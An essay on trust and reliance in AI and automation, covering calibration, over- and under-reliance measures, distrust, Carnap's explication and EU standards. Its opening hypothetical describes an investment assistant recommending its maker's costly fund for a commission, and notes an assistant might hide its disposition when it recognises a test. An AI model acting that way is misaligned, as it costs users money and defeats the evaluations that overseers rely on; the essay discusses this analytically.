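The first assistant has a stable disposition to recommend whatever suits the user, while the second recommends whatever suits its maker. At first, the maker earns the same amount from every fund, so the second assistant has no reason to recommend a bad one. Then the maker signs a deal for a commission on a fund that charges 1.2% a year, when an equally good fund charges 0.2%. The second assistant starts to recommend the expensive fund, and a user with $50,000 in it pays $600 a year instead of $100.

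Until the deal, nobody who relied on the second assistant was worse off. The assistant was in much the same position as Baier's shopkeeper. Baier thinks customers can trust a shopkeeper to want them not to come to harm, "at least as long as" this doesn't get in the way of his profits. A user who knew about the maker's finances could have relied on the assistant sensibly and stopped when the deal was announced, but one who knew only the assistant's record would have had no warning.

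The user has a good reason to prefer the first assistant even if neither assistant feels anything. They need advice that stays good when the maker's interests change, which is the part of goodwill that matters most for investing. Researchers could test for this by telling each assistant that its maker now earns a commission on one fund, asking the 200 questions again, and counting how many recommendations change. An assistant that recognised the test might still hide its disposition, which is a problem for tests of hidden aims.

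The test also can't show what the first company will do next. The company could retrain its assistant after signing a similar deal, and last year's results would then describe a product that no longer exists. So even users of the first assistant depend on the company as well as the software. If the company has publicly committed to announcing any commission before it affects the advice, users can hold it to that commitment and have time to move their savings.

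## Appropriate trust and appropriate distrust

Users should trust the second investment assistant less once it starts recommending its maker's expensive fund. Researchers who study how people work with automation usually want trust to match what a system can do, which sometimes means more trust and sometimes less.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, used four terms for how people deal with automation:

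- use, when operators choose to switch automation on or off
- misuse, when people rely on automation too much and fail to monitor it, or make biased decisions
- disuse, when people neglect or underuse automation
- abuse, when designers automate a task, and managers introduce the result, without enough regard for how it will affect the people who work with it

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours, is a well-known case of misuse. The ship left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. According to Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003), its GPS receiver lost the satellite signals shortly after departure, and investigators later found that the antenna had separated from its cable. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot was not programmed to detect this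 change, so it no longer corrected for wind, current or waves, according to a safety letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1997). The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the NTSB estimated the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

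In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line, the board listed the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge system as part of the probable cause, but it also blamed the cruise line. The accident also has an element of abuse, because the design left the officers to notice a fault that the autopilot couldn't detect.

Disuse often starts with false alarms. Suppose an engine has a fault in one of every 1,000 checks, and a detector catches 99% of the faults but gives a false alarm in 2% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks, it will give 99 real alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about one alarm in 21 is real. A crew that learns to ignore the detector is responding to a real weakness, but it will also miss the 99 faults the detector catches. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who choose an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare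 the fault is.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See described more exactly how trust can fail to fit a system. Suppose someone uses three translation programs, which get 60%, 80% and 95% of sentences right, and expects them to get 76%, 78% and 80% right. (Trust is more than an expected success rate, but the simplification makes the terms easier to explain.)

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. This user is well calibrated on average, since their expectations average 78% and the programs' results average just over 78%. But they trust the worst program too much and the best one too little.

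Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. The user's trust has poor resolution here, because the programs differ by 35 percentage points but the user's expectations differ by only 4. A user whose trust had good resolution would notice that one program makes eight times as many mistakes as the other.

Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular part of a system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a user might trust a program to translate menus but not contracts. With high temporal specificity, they would trust a speech translator less while a train was passing. With low specificity, a user has a single opinion of the whole system, and that opinion changes slowly if at all.

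A general tendency to trust machines isn't the same as overtrust. Lee and See cite an experiment that tested how well people detected automation failures. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to changes in the automation, but think this needs more research.

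In machine learning, "calibration" usually refers to a model's confidence, whereas for Lee and See it refers to a person's trust. Either can be well calibrated when the other isn't. A chatbot might state 70% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time, while its user believes all of them. Another might state 99% confidence in equally accurate answers, while an experienced user expects three in ten to be wrong. Researchers who report that they have "calibrated trust" by improving a model's confidence scores are making a claim about people they haven't studied.

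### One hundred decisions

Suppose Dana and Eli each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from a program that is right 80 times. Dana accepts all of it. Eli accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject. For Eli,

agreement = (70 + 5) ÷ 100 = 75%

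over-reliance = 5 ÷ 20 = 25%

under-reliance = 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5%

The table also includes Faye, who accepts three-quarters of the advice without considering whether it is right.

| | Dana | Eli | Faye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80 of 80 | 70 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Agreement | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Over-reliance | 100% | 25% | 75% |
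| Under-reliance | 0% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 85 | 65 |

Measuring trust by agreement would make Dana look like the program's best user, although Eli makes five fewer mistakes. It would also make Eli and Faye look the same, although Eli makes 20 more correct decisions than Faye.

Eli isn't the better decision-maker in every setting, though. If rejecting right advice does twice as much harm as accepting wrong advice, Dana's mistakes do 20 units of harm and Eli's do 2 × 10 + 5 = 25. The appropriate level of distrust depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

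Researchers often count reliance as appropriate when someone accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. Reported as a single percentage, this measure can mislead almost as much as agreement does. If Faye started to accept everything, her appropriate reliance would rise from 65% to 80%, but she would be no better at spotting mistakes. The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) may have had a similar effect. They raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, and there was no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

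### What people would have decided alone

Eli accepted 87.5% of the right advice but, like Anna with the beer review, may already have had the same answer in many of those cases. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask for a first answer too, and leave out the cases where it matches the advice. They then calculate two figures:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

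relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose Eli was already right in 50 of the 80 cases where the advice was right, and switched to the right answer in 20 of the other 30. Eli's relative AI reliance is 20 ÷ 30, or 67%. If Eli started with the right answer in 16 of the 20 cases where the advice was wrong, and kept it in 15, relative self-reliance is 15 ÷ 16, or 94%. So Eli resists bad advice very well but could make better use of good advice, which the 87.5% figure partly obscured.

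Schemmer and colleagues tried these measures in an experiment with 200 people. Each person judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake and could change each answer after seeing a program's advice. The program was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw explanations from LIME that highlighted influential words.

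| | Advice only | Advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Trust rating, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

People given explanations followed more of the good advice without clearly following more of the bad, although the improvement was only just statistically significant. Their trust ratings hardly differed from those of people given no explanations, so a researcher who used only the ratings would have concluded that the explanations did nothing. The questionnaire covered some aspects of goodwill as well as reliability, since one of its four statements was about whether the AI would keep the person's best interests in mind.

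Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if a person and a program do better together than either does alone, which neither group achieved. This standard doesn't suit every task. They mention an earlier example in which automation is right 99% of the time and a person 50%. If nobody can tell which of the automation's answers are wrong, the person should accept them all. But the two would then do only as well as the automation alone, so this sensible reliance wouldn't count as appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues partly avoid the problem by focusing on tasks where many of the program's mistakes follow patterns that people might learn to recognise.

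### Following the program in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can also give contradictory results. Suppose a program gets 80 of 100 decisions right and a person using it gets 75. Following it every time would have been better, so the person seems to rely on it too little. But if 13 of the person's 25 mistakes came from accepting wrong advice and 12 from rejecting right advice, over-reliance looks like the larger problem.

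Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow a program from how well they choose when to follow it. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that the person follows the program when they disagree with it. The appropriate level is that of a perfectly rational person who has the same information and follows whichever answer is more likely to give a good result.

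Suppose Gita disagrees with a program about 100 yes-or-no cases. The program is right in 90% of the 60 routine cases but only 30% of the 40 unusual ones, where Gita is right the other 70% of the time. Gita does best if she follows the program in the routine cases and ignores it in the unusual ones, which gives 54 + 28 = 82 right answers on average. Always following it would give 54 + 12 = 66.

Gita follows it in 50 of the routine cases and 20 of the unusual ones. On average she gets

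50 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.7 = 66

right, no more than if she had followed the program blindly. Someone who followed it in 70 cases but chose them perfectly would get 78 right. Guo and colleagues compare the losses with the most that a perfectly rational person could gain over the better of two simple policies, always following the program and never following it. Here that is 82 − 66 = 16.

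reliance loss = (82 − 78) ÷ 16 = 0.25

discrimination loss = (78 − 66) ÷ 16 = 0.75

Gita follows the program in 70 cases when she should follow it in 60, but this causes only a quarter of her loss. The rest comes from following it in the wrong cases. Warning her to trust the program less might lower her reliance to the ideal 60% and still leave most of the loss. Teaching her to recognise unusual cases could eliminate that remaining loss.

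Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues and found a similar pattern. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions did. In an older study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained very little from considering the participants' answers. That study could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together, whatever explanations the participants saw.

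A perfectly rational person is a very high standard. The main reanalysis assumes that each case's details reveal the right answer, so some of the discrimination loss may come from mistakes nobody could have avoided. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious method that groups similar cases, and it supported the same conclusions.

### Trying to improve reliance on a language model

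Explanations rarely produce appropriate reliance and sometimes make it worse, according to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three other ways of presenting advice from GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. They gave 400 people two difficult LSAT questions and two photographs of jars in which to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans. Participants answered alone, saw the advice and answered again, with a small bonus for good answers. Some saw the plain advice, and the others saw one of three versions:

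- advice with a disclaimer that reminded them to verify it
- advice with the model's uncertain words highlighted in red or pink
- advice that argued for an answer without stating it

The table gives results for the LSAT questions, on which half of the advice was wrong. It covers only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The ratio is the share of right advice that participants followed, divided by the share of wrong advice they followed. A ratio of 1 would mean they followed right and wrong advice at the same rate.

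| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

All three changes helped people reject wrong advice, but two also seemed to make people follow less of the right advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence for disclaimers, since it comes from two questions and no version improved the ratio for the jars. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer.

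The highlighting directly tests whether showing a model's uncertainty helps people decide when to rely on it. Words appeared in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if it was below about 61%. But a word can have a low probability just because several synonyms would fit, and the model can give a high probability to every word in a false sentence. Participants who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw the plain version did, and they weren't significantly better at choosing when to follow it.

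Overall, participants got 36.0% of the LSAT answers right alone and 46.1% with advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice. Their confidence was a poor guide to this choice, because it rose more when they relied wrongly than when they relied appropriately.

These measures record what people do, which is related to trust but different from it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more willingness to rely on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but their reported willingness accounted for only about 18% of the variation. A paper that measures appropriate reliance and calls it "appropriate trust" therefore still narrows the meaning of trust, although appropriate reliance is a much better measure than agreement.

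### Distrust is more than a lack of trust

Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of what a system can do. By that definition, distrust is always a mistake, which leaves no word for well-founded suspicion of a bad system. In ordinary use, distrust is a negative expectation about someone's competence or intentions, and it may be right or wrong. It also differs from a lack of trust, since someone who has never heard of a chatbot neither trusts nor distrusts it.

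Katherine Hawley's commitment account explains this middle ground between trust and distrust. She says that distrusting someone means believing they have a commitment and not relying on them to keep it. Someone who usually eats a colleague's leftovers can bring a sandwich one day without distrusting the colleague, who never promised any food. Similarly, a user who doesn't ask a homework chatbot about medicines needn't distrust it, if its maker never offered it for that purpose. But a user who expects the maker to break its promise to delete private conversations does distrust the maker.

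Lewicki, McAllister and Bies, in *Trust and Distrust* (1998), argued that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, not opposite ends of one scale. They described trust as confident positive expectations about someone's conduct and distrust as confident negative ones. People who work together depend on each other for many things, so they can have high trust and high distrust at the same time. The table applies the four combinations of high and low trust and distrust to AI tools.

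| | Low distrust | High distrust |
|---|---|---|
| **Low trust** | An app the user has never tried | An app that gave bad answers and leaked the user's data |
| **High trust** | A navigation program that has worked for years | A coding assistant that writes good code but sometimes deletes files |

Someone can have mixed expectations of a program even about a single task. The coding assistant might not be an example, because its user may trust it to do one thing and distrust it to do another, and that combination would disappear once the user specified X in "A trusts B to do X". But a user of the second investment assistant could be confident that it can identify the best fund and still suspect that it will recommend a different one. "Medium trust" would describe that attitude poorly, because it leaves out that the user should worry about the commission and not the calculations.

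In *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023), Peters and Visser apply the distinction between trust and distrust to research on explanations. They propose that users need a healthy amount of distrust alongside trust to prevent overtrust and disuse, and that researchers should evaluate both trust and distrust.

Scharowski and colleagues, in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), studied the questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, along with a newer one. Participants watched trustworthy and untrustworthy versions of a chatbot or a self-driving car. Their answers supported treating trust and distrust as two distinct constructs. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because people sometimes respond differently to negatively worded statements whatever the subject.

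Researchers who combine all the answers into one score can't distinguish a user who finds a system reliable but is suspicious of it from one who has no opinion. Suppose a user rates the system's reliability 6 out of 7 and their suspicion of it 6 out of 7. Reversing the suspicion rating turns it into 2, so the average is 4. A user with no opinion, who answers 4 to both, gets the same score. The first user has something specific to investigate, while the second may just need to try the system.

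### When distrust is unfair

A patient who refuses a skilled surgeon because of the surgeon's accent treats the surgeon unfairly and may get worse care. A program that reads scans probably can't be wronged in this way, but when people distrust it without good reason, the patients it would have helped can still lose out, and so can the people who built it carefully.

Distrust of a good system is hard to correct. A radiologist who switches off a good program after one conspicuous mistake never finds out that it would have read the next 200 scans correctly. Distrust can also start without any experience of the system. Lee and See note that reputation and gossip affect how much people trust someone they have never dealt with, so one company's unreliable chatbot may damage trust in a competitor's better one.

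People can also have good reasons to distrust something that deserves their trust. If hospitals have treated a patient's community badly for decades, the patient may reasonably distrust a new diagnostic program, even if it works equally well for everyone. The right response is to give the patient evidence about how the program performs for people like them, preferably from someone other than the hospital, rather than to urge them to be more trusting.

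### Comparing a person's trust with a machine's score

Matching trust to capability seems to require measuring both on the same scale. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a chatbot that tries to measure both during a conversation. It scores the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness from 0 to 1, and reports "over-trust" when the trust score is too far above the trustworthiness score and "under-trust" when it is too far below. Fifteen people tried the chatbot on tasks in hiring, finance or law, with 144 recorded steps in total.

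All 15 sessions began in "under-trust" before anyone had used the chatbot. The system's starting score, 0.925, was its language model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The users' starting scores averaged 0.658 and came from a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 7, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Even with the most lenient threshold, 0.08, a user needed a score of at least 0.845, or an average answer above 6 out of 7, to count as well calibrated. The participants were fairly willing to trust the chatbot, and their intention to trust it averaged about 5 out of 7.

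The standard message for users who trusted the chatbot too little was that they could "rely on it to improve efficiency". This could be bad advice for someone about to assess evidence in a legal dispute, because a good result on a general test is weak evidence that the chatbot will cite the right cases.

The scores were no easier to interpret once the sessions began. An observer adjusted the system's score according to how serious each event seemed, so the score didn't directly measure the quality of the answers. Updates to the user's score gave about 85% of the weight to accepting or rejecting an answer and the rest to ratings, so "trust" again mostly meant agreement. The starting questionnaire counted worries about privacy as a sign of more trust because the researchers hadn't reversed the scoring for those answers. They also set a stricter threshold for legal tasks so that the program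 would call for intervention more readily, but it did so less often there than in hiring or finance.

Ding and colleagues report most of these problems themselves and present the study as a test of the design, not of its users. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the comparison between the two scores. They recommend starting with evidence about the task at hand and keeping the evidence behind each score, so that a program can determine whether a gap comes from the user or the system. Both changes would help, but a user's 0.7 and a system's 0.7 could still mean different things. It would be easier to ask people how many of the next ten answers they expect to be right, then count how many are. This would leave out much of what trust involves, but it would compare two numbers of the same kind.

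### The hiker and the shortest path

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that right answers can't be counted for many decisions, because it is impossible, even in principle, to know which answers are right. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in an unfamiliar trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury.

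The hiker relied on the tool, and the tool was right about the distance. By the usual measures, this is appropriate reliance. But the hiker might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or call someone more experienced. Asking whether the hiker trusted the tool to the right degree leaves out these other ways of dealing with the uncertainty.

Benk and Sokol think that matching trust to trustworthiness depends on three assumptions, which fit some decisions much better than others:

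- someone can know whether the AI's output is correct
- the standard for judging it stays the same
- the goals and options are fixed before the AI gives its advice

All three assumptions hold when someone judges whether a hotel review is fake and researchers know who wrote it. This is called a small-world problem because the possible situations and their consequences are known. In a large-world problem, such as choosing a career, some of these are unknown or can't be known. The second assumption can fail because talking to an AI may change what people want. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad and, over a week of conversations, starts to care more about salary and less about living near family. The advice to go may look good by their new priorities and bad by their old ones, so there is no fixed standard for judging it.

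Researchers have nevertheless extended trust calibration from industrial automation to medicine, policing and investment. Benk and Sokol also cite a 2026 study by Ojewale and colleagues that applied it to language models supporting personal, legal, medical and scientific decisions. Benk and Sokol argue that experimenters often make such problems measurable by turning them into small-world problems, where the difficult part, deciding what the options and goals are, is done before the participants arrive.

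Benk and Sokol reply to two counterarguments. The first is that people naturally judge decisions by their results, so most would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after a head injury, however good the reasoning was. Benk and Sokol accept that this makes their proposal harder to adopt, but they would still judge a decision by whether its structure represented the person's goals and whether the strategy was suitable. The second is that trust calibration only needs better mathematics, such as the framework by Guo and colleagues. Benk and Sokol answer that this framework requires known payoffs and a best possible policy, so it works only when the decision problem is already settled. In Gita's example, somebody had to know which cases were routine, how often the program was right on each kind of case, and what counted as a good result.

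The hiker example is a weaker objection to trust calibration than the argument about changing goals. The tool could be trusted to find the shortest path, but the hiker needed a safe one. Lee and See's concept of functional specificity covers this mistake, since a hiker whose trust was specific enough would have relied on the tool for distances and looked elsewhere for advice about storms. Specificity doesn't help the person considering a job abroad, who can't say in advance what they are trusting the chatbot to do.

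Benk and Sokol accept that calibrating trust is useful for well-defined problems. They want AI to help people work out their goals and options, as well as choose between options. People would still rely on such a tool, for example, not to leave out an important option, and could reasonably ask how well it does that. Researchers could test part of this by asking experienced mountain guides what options they would consider at the fork in the trail, then checking whether the tool mentions those options, including turning back.

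## When a narrow definition is justified

Researchers often have good reasons to define trust narrowly. Nobody knows how to test everything people mean by the word, but somebody could check next week whether an AI tool mentions turning back to a hiker, even though that covers only a small part of what the hiker needs from it. Philosophers have argued for decades about when it helps to replace a vague concept with an exact one.

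### What a partial measure can do

A hospital has no obvious way to disprove a maker's claim that its pneumonia program is trustworthy. But if the maker claims that the program is right 90% of the time for patients over 70, the hospital can test that claim on a few hundred past scans. A program that is right only 60% of the time for these patients would fail the test. Researchers need measurable terms so that false claims can be detected.

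A partial measure is good at exposing failures. A program that reads scans has to be competent at it to be trusted with the task, so a high error rate is enough to show that the program isn't trustworthy. Similarly, GPT-4's low DecodingTrust score for stereotype bias under hostile instructions is a useful warning whichever theory of trust is correct. A good score doesn't establish that a program is trustworthy, because the program may lack something else that trust requires.

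No single paper can study all of trust. A team testing NIST's seven characteristics on ten tasks with three kinds of user would have to run 210 experiments, and it still wouldn't have studied goodwill. Waiting for an agreed definition would be worse, because philosophers have been arguing about Baier's account since 1986, and doctors would be using untested programs in the meantime.

### Carnap's four criteria

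The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) gives the example of planets. When astronomers discovered Eris, an icy object more massive than Pluto, they couldn't use the everyday concept of a planet to settle whether Eris was the tenth planet. So they wrote a new definition, which excluded both Eris and Pluto.

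To explicate a word, which means to replace its inexact concept with an exact one, a writer must first specify which use of the word they mean. The logician Alfred Tarski explicated "true" as it occurs in "true sentence", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, and "true friend" would need a separate explication. "Trust" also has different uses. A radiologist's trust in a program's reading of one scan may need a different exact concept from a patient's trust in the hospital.

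Carnap then judged the new concept by four criteria, each a matter of degree:

- similarity: it can do the old concept's work in most of the cases where people used the old one
- exactness: it has explicit rules of use
- fruitfulness: it helps people to formulate general laws or prove theorems
- simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria allow

His example was warmth, which people judge by how things feel. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, so the two concepts are similar. Temperature has exact rules of use, set by thermometers, and appears in laws such as the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's temperature to its pressure and volume. Both the rules and the laws are simple.

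Pinder argues that Carnap's test of fruitfulness, whether a concept leads to laws and theorems, is too narrow. The new definition of a planet gave astronomers a principled way to classify what they found, though it gave them no law. For Pinder, a concept is fruitful if it serves the purpose it was introduced for. This test suits engineering better than Carnap's.

Carnap accepted large departures from ordinary usage if they brought enough benefit. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish, against common sense, because the new classification was more useful to them. Carnap also had to separate two exact concepts that share the word "confirm". Suppose a test result raises a patient's chance of having a rare disease from 1% to 10%. The result confirms the diagnosis in the sense of adding support to it, but not in the sense of making it likely. Carnap admitted that he had sometimes confused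 these two senses.

A word can have several exact definitions for different purposes, and none of them is the only correct one. So it is acceptable in principle for one definition of "trust" to cover only the detection of errors and another to cover only what users report.

### Does an exact concept change the subject?

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that scientific substitutes for everyday concepts can't solve philosophical problems about those concepts, and that offering them is "to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

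Pinder explains the objection with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither seems wrong, yet nothing can be both warm and cold, so the plate seems to be neither. The puzzle doesn't arise for the new concept, temperature, because a thermometer can measure it and nobody expects it to match how a plate feels. But measuring the temperature doesn't explain why neither Jessica nor Luke seemed wrong.

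Suppose a patient asks whether to trust a diagnostic program whose maker also sells the treatment it recommends, and a researcher replies that the program's confidence is well calibrated. The patient still worries about the maker's motives, but can't express that worry in terms of calibration, which has nothing to do with motives.

Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome instead, and nobody accuses the bacteriologist of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher, who otherwise defends explication, pointed out that the bacteriologist's problem was never about pocketknives, whereas Strawson's philosopher wants to understand the everyday concept itself.

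Whether a narrow definition changes the subject depends on the original question. A radiology department that has to choose 50 scans to recheck needs to find likely errors, so a score that ranks doubtful answers is the right tool. Offering the same score to the patient would change the subject, because the patient asked about trust.

Carnap also thought that many problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once people state them precisely. This is partly true of trust. "Can we trust AI?" is much easier to answer once someone specifies who is trusting which program to do what. But the patient's question was already fairly precise, and it becomes more pressing when we ask how often the program recommends the maker's treatment when a cheaper one would do.

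Maher argues that people can use an exact concept to learn about the vague one. If the two agree in clear cases, we have some reason to expect them to agree in an unclear one. Pinder accepts this but adds that it requires using both concepts side by side, which he calls partial explication, instead of replacing the vague one. It also requires an account of how the two are alike.

Papers that draw a conclusion about trust from a measurement often don't explain how the two are related. This is like measuring a plate at 25°C and concluding that a particular person must find it warm.

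Researchers could supply some of the missing evidence by testing a trust score against people's judgements. Pinder describes a similar test by Jonah Schupbach of a formula for how well a hypothesis explains evidence. Participants watched someone draw coloured balls from one of two urns and judged how well each urn would explain the draws so far. On average, Schupbach's formula came closer to their judgements than rival formulas did. To test a trust score, a team could show doctors a program's past answers, with full information about how each case turned out, and compare the score with the doctors' judgements about which answers deserved their trust.

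### Judging two measures by the criteria

The table applies Carnap's criteria to two measures. One is the 2018 trust score by Jiang and colleagues, which ranks a classifier's answers. The other is the average of four benchmark dimensions that Lin and colleagues used as an indicator of trustworthiness.

| Criterion | 2018 trust score | Average of four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Met for "is this answer doubtful?" on simpler data, but not for trust in general | Covers more qualities, but can rise when a model gets worse |
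| Exactness | Met | Met for the calculation, but not for what the total represents |
| Fruitfulness | Partly met: it supports a theorem and helps with triage, but adds little on complex images | Mostly unmet |
| Simplicity | Met: it is a ratio of two distances | Met for the arithmetic, though the scores behind it come from many different tests |

The trust score is a decent explication of "doubtful answer" but a poor one of "trust". Its theorem is the kind of general result Carnap hoped for, and it would still hold if the score had a plainer name.

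The average looks more similar to trustworthiness, but it can rank one model above another that is better on three of the four dimensions, as it did with the two pruned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Carnap could accept a surprising result like this if it were useful, as it was with whales. It is hard to see a benefit here, since Lin and colleagues' best advice doesn't depend on the average. The average might still be fruitful if someone showed that it predicts how often models cause trouble for users.

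### Replacing the word

A reader can check a paper's wording by replacing "trustworthy" with the name of what the researchers measured and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

The abstract of the study by Toney-Wails and colleagues describes an analysis of "over 322,000 scientific research papers", along with national documents, "on trustworthy AI". A classifier and a keyword search selected the papers, so a more precise description would be "over 322,000 AI papers whose titles or abstracts contain a word such as 'reliability', 'bias' or 'trust'". The abstract's main conclusion, that documents use these terms in broadly similar ways, still makes sense with this description because it is about words. But the count doesn't show that researchers have written 322,000 papers about making AI trustworthy, since some of the papers use these words about other things.

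The glioma study's conclusion about the best indicator of "trust" can be restated as one about the best indicator of the program's mistakes, which the experiments support. Other claims are much weaker when restated. Someone might read the DecodingTrust average as showing that Llama-2 is more trustworthy than GPT-4. Restated, the claim is that Llama-2 has a higher average on eight sets of tests, and few people would choose a model for that reason, since a model can get full marks on one of the sets by making the same prediction about everyone.

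A reader who replaces "more trustworthy" with a narrower claim has to state literally what was measured. If the evidence is a score on the BBQ benchmark, the replacement should be "more accurate on BBQ" rather than "less biased", because a model can raise its score by reasoning better without becoming less biased. The reader still needs evidence that the measure is valid, which a literal replacement doesn't provide.

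### The defence of a loose word

Some researchers value the word because it is loose. In 1989, Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" for something that several groups can use together even though it means different things to each. They had studied a natural history museum in Berkeley, where amateur collectors, trappers and professional biologists cooperated without sharing goals. In *Rethinking trust in responsible AI*, Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues (2025) similarly propose trust as a "boundary concept" that lets disciplines cooperate while acknowledging their differences.

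Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemologies of trust*, develop the idea from discussions among leaders of interdisciplinary institutes at George Washington University. They call trust a boundary object that people interpret through four worldviews:

- technocratic, with trust as "metrology", the science of measurement
- relational, with trust as "agency and social contract"
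- critical, which sets trust against power
- pragmatic, with trust as "pedestrian verification", presumably the ordinary checks people make before relying on something

Someone with the technocratic view might ask for the pneumonia program's error rates, while someone with the critical view might ask who profits when the hospital installs it. Joubin favours the relational view. According to the Elliott School's *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026), she argues that trust is a dynamic between the user and an AI application rather than a simple property of the machine.

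*The epistemologies of trust* treats the lack of an agreed definition more as something to work with than as a danger. It attributes the disagreement to real differences between worldviews rather than a technical gap, and recommends a pluralistic approach instead of a single definition. But it also describes friction and "inherent contradictions" between the worldviews.

Letting people define trust differently is useful in a meeting, because engineers, lawyers and nurses who had to agree on a definition first might never discuss the program itself. It works less well for reporting results. If engineers report that a program is "more trustworthy" because its confidence scores improved, a nurse may take this to mean that its makers will answer for its mistakes. A project can have "trustworthy AI" as its title and still use a separate, exact term for each finding.

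### When a standard uses the word

A loose conclusion does more harm when the reader has to make an official decision. Suppose a hospital's purchasing officer must show that new software meets the European guidelines on trustworthy AI. The vendor sends a paper with a claim of "more trustworthy diagnosis" in its abstract, based on better error detection. Other researchers would look at the experiments, but the officer might take the abstract as evidence about fairness or redress, which the experiments didn't test.

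Standards can have legal effects too. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers can use European standards to show that they comply. The European Commission assesses each standard and, if it approves, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's Joint Research Centre, systems that follow the standard then get a legal presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume they meet the requirements it covers.

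The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the procedures by which it controls its own work. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies that produced the standard, announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect as a harmonised standard, the kind that carries the presumption of conformity. A provider that follows it has evidence of good management, but not of how often its program is right.

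The AI trustworthiness framework, the standards series with "trustworthiness" in its name, is unfinished. Part 1 began with a broad aim, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page at the German standards body, still describes it as a framework for the trustworthiness of AI systems in general. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging: which events a system should record, how to store and protect the records, and what documentation to provide.

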